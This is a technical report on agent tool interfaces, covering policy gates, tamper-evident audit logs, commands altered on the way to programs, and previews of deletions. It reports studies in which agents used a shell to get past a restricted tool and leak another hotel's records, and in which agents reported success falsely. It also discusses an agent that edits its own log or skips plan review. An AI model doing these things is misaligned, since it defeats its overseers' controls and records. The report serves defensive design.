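Other designs use the same idea. In *L3M* (2026), an agent system, the gate approves the exact bytes to be run, and no party both writes and runs them. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) applies the idea to operations with lasting effects, and the approval covers the operation's full input. For `delete_old_logs`, that input would be the directory and the age. None of these approvals fixes the list of files the action will delete.

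### Log records lost under simultaneous writing

When cases ran one at a time, the full architecture logged every decision, execution and result. Jing then had several processes write to the log simultaneously, as they would if a team of agents shared one gate:

| Processes writing | Records lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

The tests also left 12 broken lines, which the software skipped without warning when it read the log. The repair makes each process wait for a lock, write its record in one operation and force it onto the disk before releasing the lock. With the repair, no records were lost in five repetitions each with one, two, four and eight processes, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

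Lost records can weaken the gate as well as the audit, because the system uses the log to check whether an approval has already been used. If an entry is missing, a used approval could look new. These checks also slowed as the log grew. Finding a recent approval in a 50,000-line log took 164 milliseconds until Jing changed the search to start from the end, which reduced the time to under one millisecond.

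This failure does not depend on the form of the request, so a typed interface with an unlocked log would lose records in the same way.

### A test that would isolate the interface

Jing worked alone on one Windows 11 computer with one version of PowerShell, and wrote both the gate and the attacks on it. Other researchers could repeat the test elsewhere, but they would need a different design to compare interfaces.

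Each test case should be built around one harmful result, such as the deletion of the billing system's logs, and include shell, template and typed versions of the action that causes it. Only the interface should change between versions, while the starting files, policy and sandbox settings stay the same. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) provides a pattern for this. Its benchmark fixes the task, starting state, model and any injected fault, varies the information the tool interface gives the agent, and determines the outcome from the system's state afterwards. The benchmark compares simpler and richer tool interfaces, so it does not show how shells compare.

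The experiment needs two parts. In the first, researchers send prepared actions to the gate in all three forms to measure how well it judges each. In the second, a model reads the same planted text under each interface and chooses its own actions. The second part matters because the interface may influence the model's choice. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) found that the internal activity accompanying a model's refusals separated harmful from harmless requests less clearly when the tool descriptions were formatted schemas than when they were plain text. A typed interface could therefore make the gate more accurate but also make the model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

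The model also has to receive the same information under each interface. Sigdel and Baral (2026) ensured this in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* by generating prose descriptions and schemas from a single specification. Schemas reduced malformed calls but not badly chosen ones, although the only model they tested was very small and completed none of the tasks.

The test should also include ordinary tasks. In one version of Jing's system, a programming error made two kinds of structured request fail every time, which would have looked like better security on a test made only of attacks. Actions that only a shell can express should have their own category, so that they are neither left out of the results nor counted in favor of the typed form.

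The analysis would then use the pairs whose outcomes differ. In an invented example with 200 pairs of shell and typed actions, harm occurs only through the shell in 30 pairs and only through the typed call in 10, while the outcome is the same for both in the other 160. If the interface made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur about 0.2% of the time.

That calculation treats the pairs as independent, but variations on one attack are not independent. Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, ran 119 tasks built from only 21 templates. When Rai treated each template as the unit, two of six statistically significant results were no longer significant. Jing's 122 disguised attacks come from 15 families, so the published intervals are probably too narrow as well.

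### The nearest existing comparisons

No study in this report actually executed matched actions in all three forms. Mak and colleagues compared shells with typed tools, but they measured performance rather than resistance to attack.

*ToolRosetta* (2026) comes closest to the first part of the experiment. Demirkiran and Ernstberger used a program to rewrite actions recorded as typed calls as Python and as shell commands, then convert each version back to confirm that the tool and its arguments had not changed. Eleven AI models acting as gates judged the different versions. The table shows how the shell form changed some of their verdicts on 1,220 actions from AgentDojo.

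| Model acting as gate | Harmless actions blocked, typed form | Change with shell form | Change in harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | +47.1 points | +34.9 points |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +29.8 points | 0 |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +26.8 points | +6.2 points |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +21.2 points | +6.6 points |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.3 points | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | +2.5 points | +0.3 points |
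| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0 | 0 |

The first five are specialised safety models, and four of them blocked far more harmless actions in shell form. Results for the two general-purpose models barely changed. For these gates, the shell form mainly caused false alarms rather than missed attacks. The rewritten commands were simple, though, with one tool and its arguments on each line, and a 40-line program could turn them back into typed calls. Commands with variables, pipes or scripts would be harder to judge. Nobody ran any of the commands in the test.

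Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, ran live agents but varied the typed tool. The user had access to three hotels' records and was working on one. When the tool had a field for the hotel, the server granted all 26 requests for another hotel's records that followed a plausible business pretext. Without that field, no call could name another hotel, but in 12 trials agents used a shell to get around the tool. They then tested Claude Opus 5 on the tool without the field, both with and without a shell, and found no leaks in 15 trials of each. With so few trials, the true leak rate in either condition could be as high as 20%.

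The test also compared 27 requests sent through both a command line and MCP, with the same server enforcing the rules. The decisions matched for every request. A command line that offers only fixed operations can therefore be as restrictive as a typed tool.

Two studies compare typed calls with scripts that a model writes to call the same tools. In Rai's six-task pilot, planted instructions succeeded in 14.8% of runs with typed calls and 9.3% with scripts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) demonstrated four attacks, two that worked on both designs and two that worked only on scripts. The attacks were chosen to illustrate different stages of running generated code, so they don't measure how often either design would fail.

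## What does the log record under each interface?

A researcher testing an agent chooses the starting files and inspects them afterwards. An investigator who finds logs missing from a server has only the records that the system kept. The model may have asked for the wrong deletion, other software may have altered a correct request on its way to `find`, or the program may have done more than anyone expected. Telling these apart takes four records:

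| Record | In the shell version of the log job | What can write it |
|---|---|---|
| What the model asked for | The line of shell text in the model's reply | The harness |
| What the harness sent | That line, plus anything the harness added around it | The harness |
| What the program received | The seven strings in `find`'s argument vector | The operating system |
| What changed | The path of each deleted file | `find` or the operating system |

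An agent's transcript normally contains the model's request and the text that came back, which is empty when a `find` deletion succeeds. The response can also get lost. In a case Wang describes, an operation finishes on a server but the agent sees a timeout, as it might if the operation had never run. In tests with three model families, tools that let the agent check the final state reduced false reports about the outcome by 27.8 percentage points.

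### Three log entries for one job

Suppose a user called Ana asks for the usual cleanup. With shell generation, the harness might write this entry:

```json
{
  "call": "c-118",
  "time": "2026-12-05T09:14:02Z",
  "user": "ana",
  "tool": "bash",
  "command": "find /var/log/app -name '*.log' -mtime +30 -delete",
  "decision": "allow",
  "rule": "permitted-programs",
  "exit_code": 0,
  "output": ""
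}
```

The log entry preserves the model's text exactly, so anyone who knows `find` can work out what the command should have done. It doesn't list the deleted files or give their number. Running the same search again won't identify them, because they are gone.

Other shell commands leave even less information in the log. One line can hold several commands, and the shell normally reports only the last one's exit code. If the model had added `; echo done` to the end of this line, the entry would show an exit code of 0 even if `find` had failed. A line that reads `sh cleanup.sh` is the complete command, but an investigator can't tell what it did without the script, which the agent may have written a minute earlier and overwritten since. A digest of the file, like the one Jing's system stores with an approval, lets an investigator confirm that a surviving copy is the one that ran, but it can't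 recover the contents if no copy survives.

A template entry can separate the developer's part of the command from the model's. Leaving out the call number, time and user, which stay the same, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "template": "old-log-cleanup",
  "template_version": 4,
  "values": {"directory": "/var/log/app", "days": 30},
  "argv": ["find", "/var/log/app", "-name", "*.log",
           "-mtime", "+30", "-delete", "-print"],
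  "decision": "allow",
  "rule": "log-retention/2",
  "exit_code": 0,
  "output": "/var/log/app/october.log\n"
}
```

An investigator can find every cleanup of `/var/log/app`, or every run of version 4, without parsing commands. The version number is useful only if the developer keeps the old versions.

This template also adds `-print` after `-delete`, so `find` prints the path of each file it has deleted. `-print0` would be safer for software that reads the output, because a filename can contain a newline. A model could add the same option to a shell command, but it would have to include it every time.

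The typed entry has named fields for the result as well:

```json
{
  "tool": "delete_old_logs",
  "tool_version": "2.1.0",
  "arguments": {"directory": "/var/log/app", "older_than_days": 30},
  "decision": "allow",
  "rule": "log-retention/2",
  "result": {
    "deleted": ["/var/log/app/october.log"],
    "failed": []
  }
}
```

A developer has to write the code that produces this result. The earlier versions of `delete_old_logs` return nothing, and an error halfway through would stop them without any record of the files already deleted. This ending fixes both problems:

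```python
    deleted, failed = [], []
    for path in old:
        try:
            path.unlink()
            deleted.append(str(path))
        except OSError as error:
            failed.append(f"{path}: {error}")
    return {"deleted": deleted, "failed": failed}
```

If the whole process crashes, the list still disappears with it. A function whose deletions matter should therefore write a record after each one.

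| Question | Shell entry | Template entry | Typed entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which files? | Only the search that selected them | Each path, if the template prints it | Each path, if the function returns it |
| On whose authority? | Ana's request | Ana's request | Ana's request |
| Under which rule? | A rule that permits `find` | A rule about the directory and age | A rule about the directory and age |
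| With what result? | An exit code | An exit code and the printed paths | Lists of deletions and failures |

The tidier entries can also be misleading. If a developer changes `delete_old_logs` so that it also compresses newer logs, the log entry will still show only a deletion with the same two arguments. The same problem arises when a template runs a script that later changes. The version field helps if the developer updates it with every change, but an operator whose agent uses someone else's MCP server may not know which version is running.

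Jin and colleagues divide the record of a typed call into separate events for the permission decision, the start, and the completion or failure, each carrying the call's identifier. A refused call still leaves a decision in the log. If the log contains a start but no completion or failure, an investigator knows the call may have changed some files before it stopped.

### Recording who approved the action

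Ana's name in the entry shows only that the harness attributed the request to her. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses an invented company to show why this may not be enough. The company claims that a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. For one email, the agent's log lists a grant, which is a permission issued by a separate authorization server. The server's log shows that a user approved that recipient and that attachment four seconds before delivery. For another email, the agent's log contains only a confirmation from its chat window, and the server has no matching grant. The company's policy requires a grant, so this email contradicts the claim.

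For the log job, the stronger evidence would be a grant that names `/var/log/app` and 30 days, recorded in a log that the agent cannot write to. The fields of a template or typed call supply those values directly. A grant for a shell command has to cover either the exact text or a description that someone must later compare with the text.

An investigator may also need to know what was in the model's context. Suppose Ana wrote "keep the October logs", and the harness dropped that sentence when it later summarized a long conversation. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recording which of the user's constraints survive each summary, along with a pointer to the full transcript and its hash. It also recommends logging the task and permissions passed on if one agent hands the cleanup to another.

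### Commands that change on the way to the program

The entries so far rest on the assumption that the program received what the model wrote. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, measured how often that is true. They use "intent-execution correspondence" to mean that the computer carries out the action the model's call describes. "Intent" refers only to the call, so if the model asks to clear the wrong directory and the computer clears it, the two still correspond.

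They divide a command's path into five stages:

1. The harness encodes the model's call.
2. A wrapper hands the command to a shell.
3. The shell parses it.
4. The shell or operating system passes the arguments to the program.
5. The program parses its arguments.

Any stage can change the command. For example, some ways of starting a program on Windows remove the double quotes from `print("hi")`, so Python receives `print(hi)`.

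Rerunning thousands of old commands to check for such changes would repeat their effects. Yang and colleagues instead replaced the receiving program with a "witness", which reports what it receives and executes nothing. They compared the sent and received versions using the receiver's parser, since commands that look different can mean the same thing, as `ls logs` and `ls 'logs'` do in Bash. Comparing the text alone wrongly flagged 15 of 35 unchanged commands. The first stage where the meaning differs is the one that changed the command.

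The main data came from six developers at one company, who used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on Windows for 11 weeks. Their 261 sessions contained 47,828 shell calls, of which 11,982 were classed as at risk. A Bash call was at risk if it contained a pair of backslashes, an embedded block of text or at least 1,000 characters. A PowerShell call was at risk if it passed a program an argument that was empty or contained a space, a double quote or a backslash.

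| Agent and shell on Windows | Calls at risk | Changed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Git Bash | 7,491 | 902 | 12.0% |
| Claude Code, PowerShell 5.1 | 2,407 | 125 | 5.2% |
| Codex, PowerShell 5.1 | 2,084 | 172 | 8.3% |
| Total | 11,982 | 1,199 | 10.0% |

The 1,199 changed calls are 2.5% of all shell calls. The log-deletion command has none of the risky features, but a PowerShell command with the path `/var/log/my app` would have at least one.

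On Linux, every command passed directly to the shell as an argument arrived intact, across more than 167,000 calls, most of them from outside developers' sessions with Codex. Linux harnesses that processed the command before passing it to the shell changed some commands. Terminus-2, for example, types its commands into an interactive shell, where a tab can trigger automatic completion and an exclamation mark can bring back an earlier command. Of 245 batches of keystrokes with one of these features, 186 changed. The way a harness starts the shell therefore matters more than the operating system alone.

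The 10.0% figure may not apply to other Windows users. In sessions from two outside developers, only 7 of 657 at-risk Windows calls changed. But the figure is probably too low for the original company, because the replay used the shortest wrapper each harness generates, and longer wrappers cut off some commands that the shortest delivered intact.

Servers can also alter the values in typed calls. Yang and colleagues sent 22 MCP servers values containing quotes, backslashes and line breaks, and ten altered at least one. A server that fetches web pages turned a backslash in an address into a forward slash. When a requested table name needed quoting, a database server described a table that didn't exist. The servers reported success in these cases, and their tool descriptions did not mention the changes. The values were chosen to cause trouble, so ten out of 22 is not the rate for ordinary calls.

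### Why a log of calls and results hides the change

Launching Git Bash merged pairs of backslashes in 663 commands, and 535 of those (80.7%) ran without reporting an error. For these calls, the log shows the command the model wrote and an apparently successful result, although a different command ran.

Visible errors can also mislead about where a fault arose. The production sessions contained 426 Bash or Python parse errors. In 306 of them, the model had written valid text that was damaged on its way to the interpreter, yet the error seemed to be about the model's own text, both to the agent and to anyone reading the log. Another 84 were the model's own mistakes, and the other 36 arose in a further interpreter that the command had started.

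To test how badly this misleads, Yang and colleagues had people label the causes of 102 failures from the sessions. The labellers attributed 56 to the path. A language model given each whole transcript attributed 97 to the agent's model. When it was prompted in two other ways, its labels agreed with the people's little more than chance would predict. Checking each stage identified 54 of the 56 path failures and wrongly attributed one other failure to the path. The language model was Qwen2.5-72B, an older model, but a newer one would still lack the record of what each stage received.

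A repair experiment supports these attributions. In 173 failed benchmark runs, a stage had changed a command. Fixing that stage and repeating the same actions made 137 of those runs succeed. The same repair made none of the 187 failed runs with unchanged commands succeed. The repair usually passes the command to the shell in a file, so earlier stages have nothing to parse. The team has also deployed it in a commercial product. In Claude Code, it added about 4 milliseconds to each redirected call.

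Another test shows why a log should record what changed. Thirteen models each tried three times to save work in Git, a version-control system, with a message that contained quotation marks. All of them wrote a correct command, but Git stored the intended message in only 1 of 39 runs, and agents still reported success in 19 runs. The error is visible only in the message Git stored.

The template's `argv` field matches what the program receives on Linux. Windows gives a program a single string, so there the field records only what the harness sent.

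### What the operating system can add

The operating system handles the requests that programs make, so it can record actions that a harness misses. Linux can log each call to `execve` with its arguments. A path that the model wrote as `"$LOGDIR"` then appears in the log as the directory's actual path, and a script appears as the series of programs it starts. Linux can also log each request to delete a file.

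For the log job, an operator needs both kinds of record. The shell and template versions start `find`, which leaves an `execve` entry. The typed function deletes files from inside a program that is already running, so a log of program starts would not show the call.

These records show what happened but not why. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitoring tool of the same name that tries to connect the two. The tool uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small checked programs inside the operating system's core, to capture messages between the agent and its model and to observe system activity. It links a message to an action if the agent or one of its descendant processes performed the action, if the action followed within 100 to 500 milliseconds, or if both contain the same text, such as a filename. It increased running time by an average of 2.9% across three coding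 tasks.

This approach works poorly for delayed effects. Suppose an agent adds a nightly cleanup to the system's scheduler. Hours later the scheduler starts `find`, which is neither a descendant of the agent nor close in time to the model's message. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead labels each interaction with the model and attaches that label to the files the agent writes. Any program that later opens or runs one of those files inherits the label.

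The labels connected later actions to the interactions that had caused them in two staged attacks, one involving a scheduled job and the other a file of instructions that a separate session read later. The tool slowed three tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often labels spread to unrelated actions or fail to reach related ones. They list system calls for starting programs, writing files and using the network, but not for deleting files, which would probably have to be added to audit the log job.

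### A common format that omits the arguments by default

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how programs report their activity. It calls the record of one timed operation a span. Under its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the span for a tool call should include the tool's name and, if available, its identifier and description. Programs should record the call's arguments and results only if the operator asks for them.

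With the default settings, the shell and typed versions of the log job would look roughly like this:

```
execute_tool bash               c-118   0.8 s
execute_tool delete_old_logs    c-118   0.8 s
```

Without the arguments, the typed entry is much more useful because it still identifies the kind of action, while the shell entry could refer to anything Bash can do. Neither identifies the directory, so an investigator would need the arguments in both cases.

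OpenTelemetry's conventions have the status "Development", so their details may change. The current version is in a separate repository, according to the notice *Moved*.

Similarly, according to Zhao, the minimum audit fields in a draft standard for authorising agents include the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. A record of the log job could meet that minimum without naming the directory.

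### Secrets in the log

OpenTelemetry leaves arguments out by default because they can be large and may contain sensitive information. For example, a shell command might include a database password as an option, so logging the full command would also record the password. If a typed tool has a password field, a developer can mark it as secret and have the logger omit it. With shell text, the logger has to detect the password in the command and may miss it. Under any interface, it is safer for the tool to fetch the password from a protected store, so that the model never writes it.

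Other sensitive material may belong in the record. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a complete log can contain personal data, the full task and details of access tokens, which makes it a valuable target for attackers. For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing such content separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the span.

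*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log whose sensitive parts an operator can later erase. The system encrypts those parts and stores a digest of them alongside. After the retention period, it clears the encrypted content but keeps the digest and the decision as a record of the call. A digest does not hide a value that is easy to guess. Anyone who suspects that the directory was `/var/log/app` could compute that path's digest and compare it with the stored one, unless the system includes a secret value when it computes digests.

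### Detecting altered and missing entries

An agent with write access to its own log could change the evidence. *aiAuthZ* guards against this with a hash chain, in which each entry's digest depends on the one before:

```
hash(n) = SHA-256( hash(n-1), n, entry n )
```

SHA-256 is a standard function for computing hashes. If someone edits entry 40, its stored hash no longer matches its contents. Correcting that hash breaks the link to entry 41. A verifier can recompute the chain from the beginning and report the first mismatch.

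Someone who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute every hash after the edit, so the operator needs to copy the newest hash regularly to a place that neither this person nor the agent can alter. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites figures of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry for a chained log, which is roughly half a megabyte of storage for a thousand calls.

Signed receipts can expose false reports by the agent. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the tools signs a receipt for every call, with digests of the input and output and a count of the results. If the agent told Ana that it had deleted 200 logs and the receipt recorded 12, a checker would detect the difference. It would also detect a reported call that never took place.

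A valid chain does not prove that the log is complete, because an unrecorded action leaves no broken link. The agent may have acted outside the harness, or the logger may have failed, as it did in Jing's test when several processes wrote at once. Zhao therefore recommends comparing the log in both directions with a record that the agent doesn't write. For the log job, that record could be the operating system's list of deletions. A deletion on that list with no matching call in the log suggests that something bypassed the logger, while a reported deletion missing from the list suggests that the tool's result was wrong.

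### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after it goes on the market, and monitor its operation. The Act does not prescribe an execution interface. Zhao adds that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system, so an operator has to decide whether an exit code is enough or the log must list every deleted path.

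Under an amendment that the European Union adopted in July 2026, the duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

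Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must also keep logs for at least six months, according to aai-institute.

An agent that only clears an ordinary application's logs would probably not count as high-risk. But if `/var/log/app` held the logs of a high-risk system, the cleanup in the worked example would delete them about five months too early. The administrator would have to raise the minimum age from 30 days to at least 184, because six calendar months can last that long.

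## Can the effects of an action be seen before it runs?

An audit log can show which files a cleanup deleted, but only after they are gone, so many agents ask the user to approve a deletion first. The user normally sees the action as a line of shell text or a tool's name and arguments. For the log job, neither the `find` command nor a tool call with a directory and a number lists the files that would be deleted.

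Seeing a script's effects before it runs matters most when its text looks harmless. *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a script that a language model writes to clean up the directory containing it. When started from certain locations, the script fails to find that directory and deletes everything the user has permission to change. A reader would have to know how the shell expands one obscure expression to see this in the text, but almost anyone would notice a list of deletions that starts with `/home` and `/etc`.

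Software can list an action's effects in advance in two ways. In a dry run, a program reports what it would do without doing it. In speculative execution, the program runs on a disposable copy of the system, and other software reports what changed.

### Previewing the log job on each interface

`find` has no dry-run option, but replacing its last argument gives a usable preview:

```
find /var/log/app -name '*.log' -mtime +30 -print
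```

This lists what `find` would select, some of which it might be unable to delete. For example, the list could include a non-empty directory called `archive.log`, which `-delete` cannot remove.

With shell generation, the model has to write the command twice, once for the preview and once for the actual run. If the second version leaves out `-mtime +30`, it performs a different action from the one the user previewed and approved. The harness could derive one version from the other itself, but only for commands whose structure it understands. In `sh cleanup.sh`, for example, there is no option it could replace to produce a preview.

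With a template, the developer can write both commands in advance:

```
preview  ["find", DIRECTORY, "-name", "*.log", "-mtime", "+DAYS", "-print"]
run      ["find", DIRECTORY, "-name", "*.log", "-mtime", "+DAYS", "-delete", "-print"]
```

The model supplies a directory and an age once. The harness puts them into the first command, runs it, and shows the result. After the user approves, the harness uses the same values in the second command. The developer still has to keep the two commands consistent, but can check that when writing them.

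A typed tool can use the same code for both. Here `delete_old_logs` has a new field, `dry_run`:

```python
def delete_old_logs(directory, older_than_days, dry_run=True):
    cutoff = time.time() - older_than_days * 86400
    old = [p for p in Path(directory).rglob("*.log")
           if p.is_file() and p.stat().st_mtime < cutoff]
    if len(old) > 1000:
        raise ValueError(f"{len(old)} files match, limit is 1000")
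    if dry_run:
        return {"would_delete": [str(p) for p in old]}
    # the deletion loop follows, as before
```

Changing the age test changes both the preview and the deletion. Because the dry-run field defaults to true, a call that omits it deletes nothing. The model can still set it to false on the first call, so the policy gate has to block a deletion unless someone has approved a dry run with the same arguments.

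The preview's accuracy depends on this code. If somebody later adds a line above `if dry_run` to compress newer logs, every preview will compress them.

### Three established previews

PowerShell, Kubernetes and Terraform have offered previews of an action's effects for years. These previews differ in which software computes them, what they leave out, and whether anything requires the later run to match them.

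If you add `-WhatIf` to a PowerShell command that deletes every file in a directory, the command prints one line per file and deletes nothing. The command's own code produces these lines, as Marquette explains in *Everything you wanted to know about ShouldProcess*. Just before each change, the code calls the function `ShouldProcess` with the target's name. With `-WhatIf`, the function prints a description and returns false, so the code skips the change. Marquette recommends placing this call as close to the change as possible. The earlier steps then still run, and the user sees any errors they produce.

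A preview still makes any change that the developer left outside the `ShouldProcess` check. It can also carry out part of the action when a script or script module (a package of PowerShell functions) calls a function in another script module, because that function does not inherit `-WhatIf`. Marquette considers this very dangerous and advises developers to pass `-WhatIf` explicitly with every call.

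When the real command runs after a `-WhatIf` preview, PowerShell searches the directory again and deletes whatever it finds, which may differ from what the preview listed. The `-Confirm` option avoids this problem by pausing the real command to ask the user about each change just before making it. For 400 old logs, that could mean answering 400 questions, or choosing "Yes to All" and giving up the individual checks.

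Kubernetes runs software across groups of machines. Users send descriptions of the objects they want to a central server. Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains that the system's first dry run worked only on the user's own computer and missed the checks that the server performs. In a server-side dry run, the server does everything except store the result. It fills in default values, validates the object, lets other programs alter it, and returns the finished version. A companion command, `kubectl diff`, compares that version with the one currently in use, so users can see changes they didn't request, such as a default that the server added.

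Under the design in Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018), the server rejects a dry run if it would involve an outside program that has not declared support for dry runs, because that program could have effects of its own. The design also leaves randomly generated names and identifiers blank, because the real request would produce different ones.

A dry run has a larger omission, which is everything that happens after storage. Kubernetes relies on programs called controllers to act on stored objects, and a dry run stores none. According to the Knative project, whose software runs web services on Kubernetes, a dry run starts no containers and contacts no external systems. A user who previews a request for three copies of a program learns whether the server would accept it, but not whether the copies would start. The preview also isn't linked to the later real request, which the server processes from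 the beginning.

HashiCorp's Terraform tool creates and changes cloud resources to match a written configuration. Its `plan` command lists the changes needed, according to HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*. The user can save this plan to a file, and HashiCorp states that applying the file performs only the listed changes. The plan cannot contain values that a cloud service assigns during creation, such as a new server's address, and the service may reject a planned change.

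Before applying a saved plan, Terraform checks whether it is out of date. Terraform keeps records of the resources it manages and gives each new record a higher number. The plan file stores the number of the record it came from and an identifier for that series of records. Terraform compares both with the latest record, as a reply in the forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* describes. HashiCorp's hosted service automatically discards a saved plan if the record has changed.

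This comparison covers only Terraform's own records, so the number stays the same if someone resizes a server through the cloud provider's website. According to HashiCorp's *Command: apply*, Terraform also applies a saved plan without a confirmation prompt, on the assumption that someone has already reviewed the file. An agent with permission to run both `terraform plan` and `terraform apply` could skip that review.

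| Preview | What computes it | What it leaves out | Link to the later run |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerShell `-WhatIf` | The command's own code | Changes outside the check, which may really happen | None |
| Kubernetes server-side dry run | The server that would handle the real request | Generated names and everything controllers do afterwards | None |
| Terraform saved plan | Terraform and its plug-ins | Values that a service assigns during creation | Terraform applies only the listed changes and rejects an outdated plan |

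### A saved plan for deleting logs

The log job could copy Terraform's approach by splitting the typed tool in two. The first tool, `plan_log_deletion`, finds the old logs and stores each one's path, file number and modification time in a plan that the agent cannot edit. It returns the list with a plan number. The second tool accepts only that number:

```python
def apply_log_deletion(plan_id):
    deleted, skipped = [], []
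    for path, file_number, modified in load_plan(plan_id):
        try:
            now = os.lstat(path)
            if (now.st_ino, now.st_mtime_ns) != (file_number, modified):
                skipped.append(path)
                continue
            os.unlink(path)
            deleted.append(path)
        except OSError:
            skipped.append(path)
    return {"deleted": deleted, "skipped": skipped}
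```

Suppose the preview lists 12 log files and the user approves it the next morning. A thirteenth log passes the age limit overnight, but the plan doesn't include it, so the tool leaves it alone. The tool also skips any listed file that another program has rewritten since the preview.

This plan ties an approval to the files that the script would delete, rather than to the script's exact bytes as Jing's system did. Another program could still replace a file between the `lstat` check and the deletion, but that gap normally lasts a tiny fraction of a second, compared with a whole night for an ordinary dry run.

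A developer could build the same thing around a template by saving the paths that `find` prints. With shell generation, the harness would need a general way to turn a command's effects into a stored list, which speculative execution provides.

### MCP's hints about what a tool does

An MCP server can also describe a tool's possible effects in advance, but much more crudely. It can attach four true-or-false annotations to each tool (Model Context Protocol, 2026). `readOnlyHint` indicates that the tool changes nothing, and `destructiveHint` indicates that it may destroy or overwrite something rather than only add. The other two indicate whether a client can safely repeat a call and whether the tool deals with outside systems.

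If a server provides no annotations, the client should assume the riskiest case for each of the four points. Many servers leave the annotations out, and clients vary in how strictly they apply these cautious defaults.

Clients most often use annotations to decide when to ask for confirmation. A client might run a read-only tool immediately but show a warning before a destructive one. But an annotation applies to every call of a tool, so `delete_old_logs` has the same annotation whether a call would delete no files or 1,000, and whether `dry_run` is true or false. The two-tool version works better because the developer can mark `plan_log_deletion` as read-only and `apply_log_deletion` as destructive. A single annotation on a `bash` tool has to cover both listing files and deleting them.

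A server writes its own annotations, so it can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files. If a client skips confirmation because of that annotation, the deletion runs without anyone checking it. When the annotations were first proposed, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant in the discussion, argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The specification calls the annotations hints and lets each client decide how much weight to give them.

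The documentation for the protocol's Java software, *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations*, is stricter and tells clients never to base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server. Believing a warning is less dangerous than believing a reassurance, because if a server uses `destructiveHint` to wrongly mark a harmless tool as destructive, the user only has to answer an unnecessary question.

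A company that runs its own servers can use the servers' annotations in its policy gate. When a client needs a guarantee, Model Context Protocol recommends network controls or a sandbox. Even an accurate annotation wouldn't show the user which logs a call was about to delete.

### Running the command on a copy

The tool that Lamprou and colleagues built, called `try`, can preview a command that has no dry run. A user puts its name in front:

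```
try find /var/log/app -name '*.log' -mtime +30 -delete
```

`try` gives the command a two-layer view of the file system. The lower layer is the real file system, which the command can read but not change. The upper layer is a temporary directory that receives all changes. If the command edits a file, Linux copies the file to the upper layer and edits the copy, a technique called copy-on-write. If the command deletes a file, Linux puts a marker in the upper layer that hides the original.

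When `find` finishes, the upper layer contains only its changes. `try` lists them and prompts the user to apply or discard them. If the user applies them, `try` makes the same deletions on the real file system. Otherwise it discards the upper layer, and the logs remain unchanged.

Because `find` really ran, the list leaves out the non-empty directory that the `-print` version might have included. The copy isn't exact, though, because the command appears to run as an administrator inside `try` and so can get past some write restrictions that would stop it outside.

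Lamprou and colleagues compared `try` with the built-in dry runs of five programs. The reported effects matched for three of them. For `rename`, `try` reported each renaming as a deletion and a creation, which is equivalent. For the file-copying program `rsync`, the built-in dry run left some effects out of a log file it produced, while `try` reported them all. A built-in dry run often uses separate code from the real action, so the two can disagree. The built-in dry runs were faster because they skip the real work, taking 0.03 seconds on average compared with 0.26 seconds for `try`.

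*ShellVis* (2026) shows the effects of each command in a script separately, while `try` gives one list for the whole script. *Sandlock* (2026) confines code written by AI agents and, after the code exits, lets the user apply its file changes, discard them or set them aside.

`try` protects against mistakes but was not designed to contain a malicious program trying to escape. It can cut off a command's network access but cannot hold individual network requests for review.

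### Tether: a policy check in place of the question

Tether, which Sistla and colleagues presented in November 2026, uses the same kind of copy but lets a policy decide whether to keep the result. It handles each shell command as follows:

1. Tether starts the command in a copy-on-write layer, so its file changes don't reach the real system.
2. It records the command's system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open, write or delete files and to use the network.
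3. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request. Tether checks what the command has done so far against the policy, then forwards the request or drops it.
4. It translates the system calls into 11 general actions, such as reading, copying, deleting and uploading.
5. It checks these actions against the policy.
6. If the policy allows all of them, Tether applies the file changes to the real system. If not, it discards them.

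For the log job, the trace gives a gate the set of files the action would delete, which text or argument values alone did not provide. It shows each deletion whether the path came from a variable, a script or another program. A Tether rule could require every deleted path to be under `/var/log/app` and end in `.log`. Tether's rules match paths and compare sensitivity labels, so they cannot express the age limit or the limit of 1,000 files. Sistla and colleagues mention counting actions as a possible extension.

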